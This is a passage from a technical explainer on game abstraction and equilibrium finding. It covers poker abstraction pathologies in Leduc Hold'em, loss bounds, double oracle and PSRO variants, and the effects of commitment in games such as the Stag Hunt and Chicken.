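Poker programs have relied heavily on abstraction, which replaces a game with a smaller one that resembles it. Two-player Texas Hold'em has about 10¹⁸ states even with fixed bet sizes. Sandholm (2015), in *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games*, describes the usual procedure, in which a program builds a smaller game, finds an approximate equilibrium of it, and translates the resulting strategy back to the full game. To make the game smaller, the program can group hands of similar strength and play them all the same way, or consider only a few bet sizes.

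Two-player poker is zero-sum, so every outcome is Pareto-optimal, but a strategy may still guarantee less than the player's security level. Researchers measure this shortfall, which they call the strategy's exploitability.

Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, tested whether a finer abstraction gives a less exploitable strategy, as poker researchers had generally assumed. They used Leduc Hold'em, which is small enough to solve exactly. The deck has two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player gets one private card and bets, then sees a shared card and bets again. A player who pairs the shared card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins.

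The table gives the first player's exploitability in thousandths of a small bet per hand. The first two columns list which private cards each player could tell apart in the smaller game. In all the reduced views, a player also knew whether the shared card matched its own, but nothing else about it.

| Player's view | Opponent's view | Exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| King or not | King or not | 272.2 |
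| King or not | All three ranks | 274.1 |
| All three ranks | All three ranks | 359.9 |
| Full game | All three ranks | 491.0 |
| No ranks | Full game | 219.3 |
| King or not | Full game | 69.0 |
| All three ranks | Full game | 55.2 |

Letting both players tell jacks from queens raised the exploitability from 272.2 to 359.9. A smaller game can have many equilibria, so the program might have found a bad one. Waugh and colleagues therefore computed the least exploitable equilibrium of the finer game, and its exploitability was still 357.7.

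The same thing happened with bet sizes. When players could only bet everything they had, the resulting strategy's exploitability was 238.0. Adding a bet equal to the pot raised it to 373.3. With four bet sizes, however, it fell to 94.0.

A small zero-sum game from the same paper shows the cause. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

| | a | b | c | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
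| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

The row player can guarantee its security level of 16/3, or about 5.33, by playing A with probability 1/9. If it considers only a and b, any mix that uses A with probability 3/8 or less is an equilibrium strategy. One of these is the true maximin strategy, and even the worst guarantees 3.75 in the full game. If the row player also considers c, the only equilibrium strategy uses A with probability 5/11 and guarantees 3.27. Adding c makes A more attractive because A does well against c, but the row player still overlooks d, the action against which A does worst.

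The error disappears if the smaller game restricts only the player's own options. A refinement then can't lower the player's best guarantee, by the inclusion argument behind MEGA's security level. This is why exploitability falls steadily from 219.3 to 55.2 in the last three rows of the Leduc table. But a game with even one unrestricted player is usually still too large to solve.

If both sides are restricted, it's possible to bound the loss by how much the merged options differ. Suppose a player ignores partner action b′ because b′ never pays it more than ε less than some action b that it does consider. Ignoring a partner action can't lower the apparent security level, so the player's new maximin strategy earns at least v₁ against every action it considered. Against b′ it earns at most ε less than against b. It therefore guarantees at least

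v₁ − ε.

In the small game above, b is the closest substitute for d, and the row player's payoff against d is up to 4 lower than against b. The bound on the row player's loss from ignoring d is therefore 4, and the actual loss is about 2.06.

Games with many moves need more complex bounds. According to Sandholm, the first general framework, by Sandholm and Satinder Singh in 2012, covered stochastic games. Christian Kroer and Sandholm then developed bounds for games with hidden information in which players remember everything they have seen. In *Extensive-Form Game Imperfect-Recall Abstractions With Bounds* (2014), they extended the bounds to abstractions that make a player forget some earlier details, which leaves room to represent recent ones more precisely.

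Results from full-sized poker are also more encouraging than those from Leduc. Sandholm reports that finer abstractions have generally produced programs that beat others, and that they have also lowered exploitability in fixed-bet Texas Hold'em.

Flexible bet sizes remained a weakness even for the best programs of the time. An opponent can bet an amount that isn't in the smaller game, and the program must then treat it as one that is. If the bet x lies between allowed sizes y and z, all measured in multiples of the pot, a formula that most leading teams adopted treats it as the smaller size y with probability

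(z − x)(1 + y) / ((z − y)(1 + x)).

A program whose allowed bets are one and nine times the pot treats a bet of five times the pot as a pot-sized bet a sixth of the time. A simpler rule based on distance would do so half the time, and Sandholm calls that rule highly exploitable.

Outside zero-sum games, abstraction can also lose good equilibria. Merging actions that give the player similar payoffs protects its security level, but equilibria depend on both players' payoffs. If the payoffs from b and b′ differ by at most ε for both players, replacing b′ with b in any stage equilibrium changes each player's payoff by at most ε, and neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating. If the payoffs are similar for the player but not for its partner, the partner may have a strong reason to use b′, which the player's abstraction has removed.

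In a repeated game, abstraction merges histories. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who treats all histories alike must use the same probabilities in every round, so its partner's best response is to defect forever. The player can still guarantee 1 by defecting, but it can't sustain cooperation. If it distinguishes histories by whether the partner cooperated in the last round, it can play tit-for-tat again. A crude abstraction can therefore preserve both the guarantee and the possibility of cooperation if it keeps the information a player needs to carry out a threat.

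### Growing a population of strategies

Brown and Sandholm, in *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games*, point out a circular problem with abstraction. It is hard to know which actions to keep without solving the game, but the game is too large to solve without discarding some. The double oracle method, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, gets round this by choosing the actions as it goes:

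1. Start with one or a few actions for each player.
2. Find an equilibrium of the restricted game, in which the players can use only these actions.
3. For each player, find a best response to the other's equilibrium strategy from all the actions in the full game.
4. Add any new best responses and return to step 2. If neither player can gain from an action outside the restricted game, stop.

When the method stops, the restricted equilibrium is an equilibrium of the full game. If the game is zero-sum, each player's equilibrium strategy is then also a maximin strategy. Before the method stops, a player's restricted equilibrium strategy may guarantee very little. The next table shows the method applied to the game with actions A and B, starting from B and c.

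| Row player's actions | Column player's actions | Row player's equilibrium strategy | Payoff in the restricted game | Payoff guaranteed in the full game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | c | B | 5 | 5 |
| A, B | c | A | 8 | 0 |
| A, B | c, d | A with probability 1/9 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

Adding A appears to raise the row player's payoff from 5 to 8, but it cuts the guarantee to 0 because the column player can answer with d. Once d is in the restricted game, the row player finds its true maximin strategy. The method stops there without considering a or b.

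Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, extends the idea to games too large to write out as a payoff table. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) describes it as a double oracle that adds whole policies instead of single actions. A reinforcement learning program learns an approximate best response by playing against the current mixture of the opponent's policies. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) explains that PSRO then fills in the payoff table for its population by simulating play between each pair of policies. The guarantee depends on how accurate these approximations are, because training that misses the opponent's best reply can't reveal the weakness that reply exploits.

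In the middle row of the table, the row player already has both actions it needs to guarantee 5.33, but it fails to do so because it considers only c when choosing between them. Some newer methods, including Anytime PSRO and *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*, choose the mixture with the highest guaranteed payoff against all the opponent's strategies in the full game. In the example, they would choose A with probability 1/9 as soon as A was available.

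PSRO can also add more strategies than it needs. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, consider any rule that chooses the mixture to train against using only the payoffs within the population. They prove that in some games of every size, PSRO with such a rule either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. With 100 strategies per player, that means at least 99 additions, though in some of these games a rule that uses the full payoff table would need at most three.

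Their method, Global PSRO, trains responses to several mixtures and estimates how exploitable the population's best mixture would be after adding each one. It adds the response with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent's best reply to the resulting mixture. In tests on several zero-sum games, it came closer to equilibrium than earlier methods with the same amount of simulated play. However, estimating exploitability requires training more opponents.

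In general-sum games, the starting strategies can determine which equilibrium the method finds, so reaching an equilibrium is not enough. In the Stag Hunt, if both players start with only Hare, the method stops at once with payoffs of (0.5, 0.5), because Hare is the best response to Hare. This population keeps the security level of 0.5 but loses the Pareto-optimal equilibrium. If both players start with only Stag, the method stops at that equilibrium, with payoffs of (1.0, 1.0), but Stag alone guarantees only 0.1.

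Populations of repeated-game strategies have the same problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who start with tit-for-tat stay at (3, 3), since no strategy earns more against tit-for-tat, while two who start with constant defection stay at (1, 1).

In *A-PSRO*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) try to steer the search towards better equilibria. They score a strategy by its "advantage", the payoff it earns when the partner plays a best response to it. In a zero-sum game, this is the payoff the strategy guarantees, so raising it also improves security. In a general-sum game, a strategy with a higher advantage can guarantee a lower payoff. For example, Stag has an advantage of 1.0 and Hare 0.5, although Hare is safer.

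Hu and colleagues explain in a preprint of the paper that the program starts its search from ten random mixtures of the strategies it has, running fictitious play from each to find an equilibrium. It keeps the equilibrium strategy with the highest advantage, then looks for a small shift towards some action that would raise the advantage further. In an enlarged Stag Hunt and a general-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors, this search consistently found the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, while other versions of PSRO often stopped at worse ones. It also achieved the highest total payoffs on average in 100 random games.

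The theory does not cover these results. Hu and colleagues' theorems for general-sum games assume that when the partner has several best responses, they all give the player the same payoff. Even the ordinary Stag Hunt violates this assumption. If a player hunts stag two-thirds of the time, Stag and Hare are equally good for its partner, but the player gets 0.93 if the partner picks Stag and 0.23 if it picks Hare.

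Advantage is also a poor guide when the players prefer different equilibria. In Chicken, daring has an advantage of 4 and yielding an advantage of 1, so two players who each maximised their own advantage would both dare and crash, as two players using Bully do.

### Gaining by giving up options

A player can sometimes gain by having fewer options, as long as its partner knows. In Powers and Shoham's game with Up and Down, the only stage equilibrium is (Down, Left), which pays (2, 1). Suppose the row player deletes Down and the column player sees this. The column player's best response to Up is Right, which raises both players' payoffs, to (3, 2).

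The deletion still lowers the row player's security level, since Down guarantees 2 and Up guarantees only 1. By the same inclusion argument, deleting a player's own options cannot raise its security level. An equilibrium payoff can rise because it also depends on how the partner responds. If the column player didn't know that Down was gone, it would keep playing Left, and the row player would get 1 instead of 2.

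Game theorists call a player who makes a visible commitment of this kind a Stackelberg leader. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a case in which the commitment does not lower the leader's security level. Alice can lend Bob money or walk away. If she lends it, Bob's program can cooperate, which earns each of them 20, or take the money, which earns Bob 100 and costs Alice 100. Alice expects the program to take the money, so she walks away and both get 0. If Bob visibly removed the option to take it, Alice would lend and both would get 20. Bob's security level is 0 either way, because Alice can always walk away.

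Even a small fee for checking can remove the benefit. Suppose Bob's program may randomise, and Alice can pay to learn its probabilities but not its actual choice. Once she has paid, she will lend if the program cooperates more than five-sixths of the time, so Bob has no reason to make it cooperate much more often than that. At that rate she can't recover the fee, so in the only equilibrium she doesn't check and walks away as before. Kovařík and colleagues note that if she could instead pay to learn the actual choice, one equilibrium would leave both players better off than if she walked away.

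In a repeated game, the column player can learn about a commitment by watching, for example when the row player uses Bully and keeps playing Up. Because the row player hasn't deleted Down, it can go back to guaranteeing itself 2 if the column player never learns.
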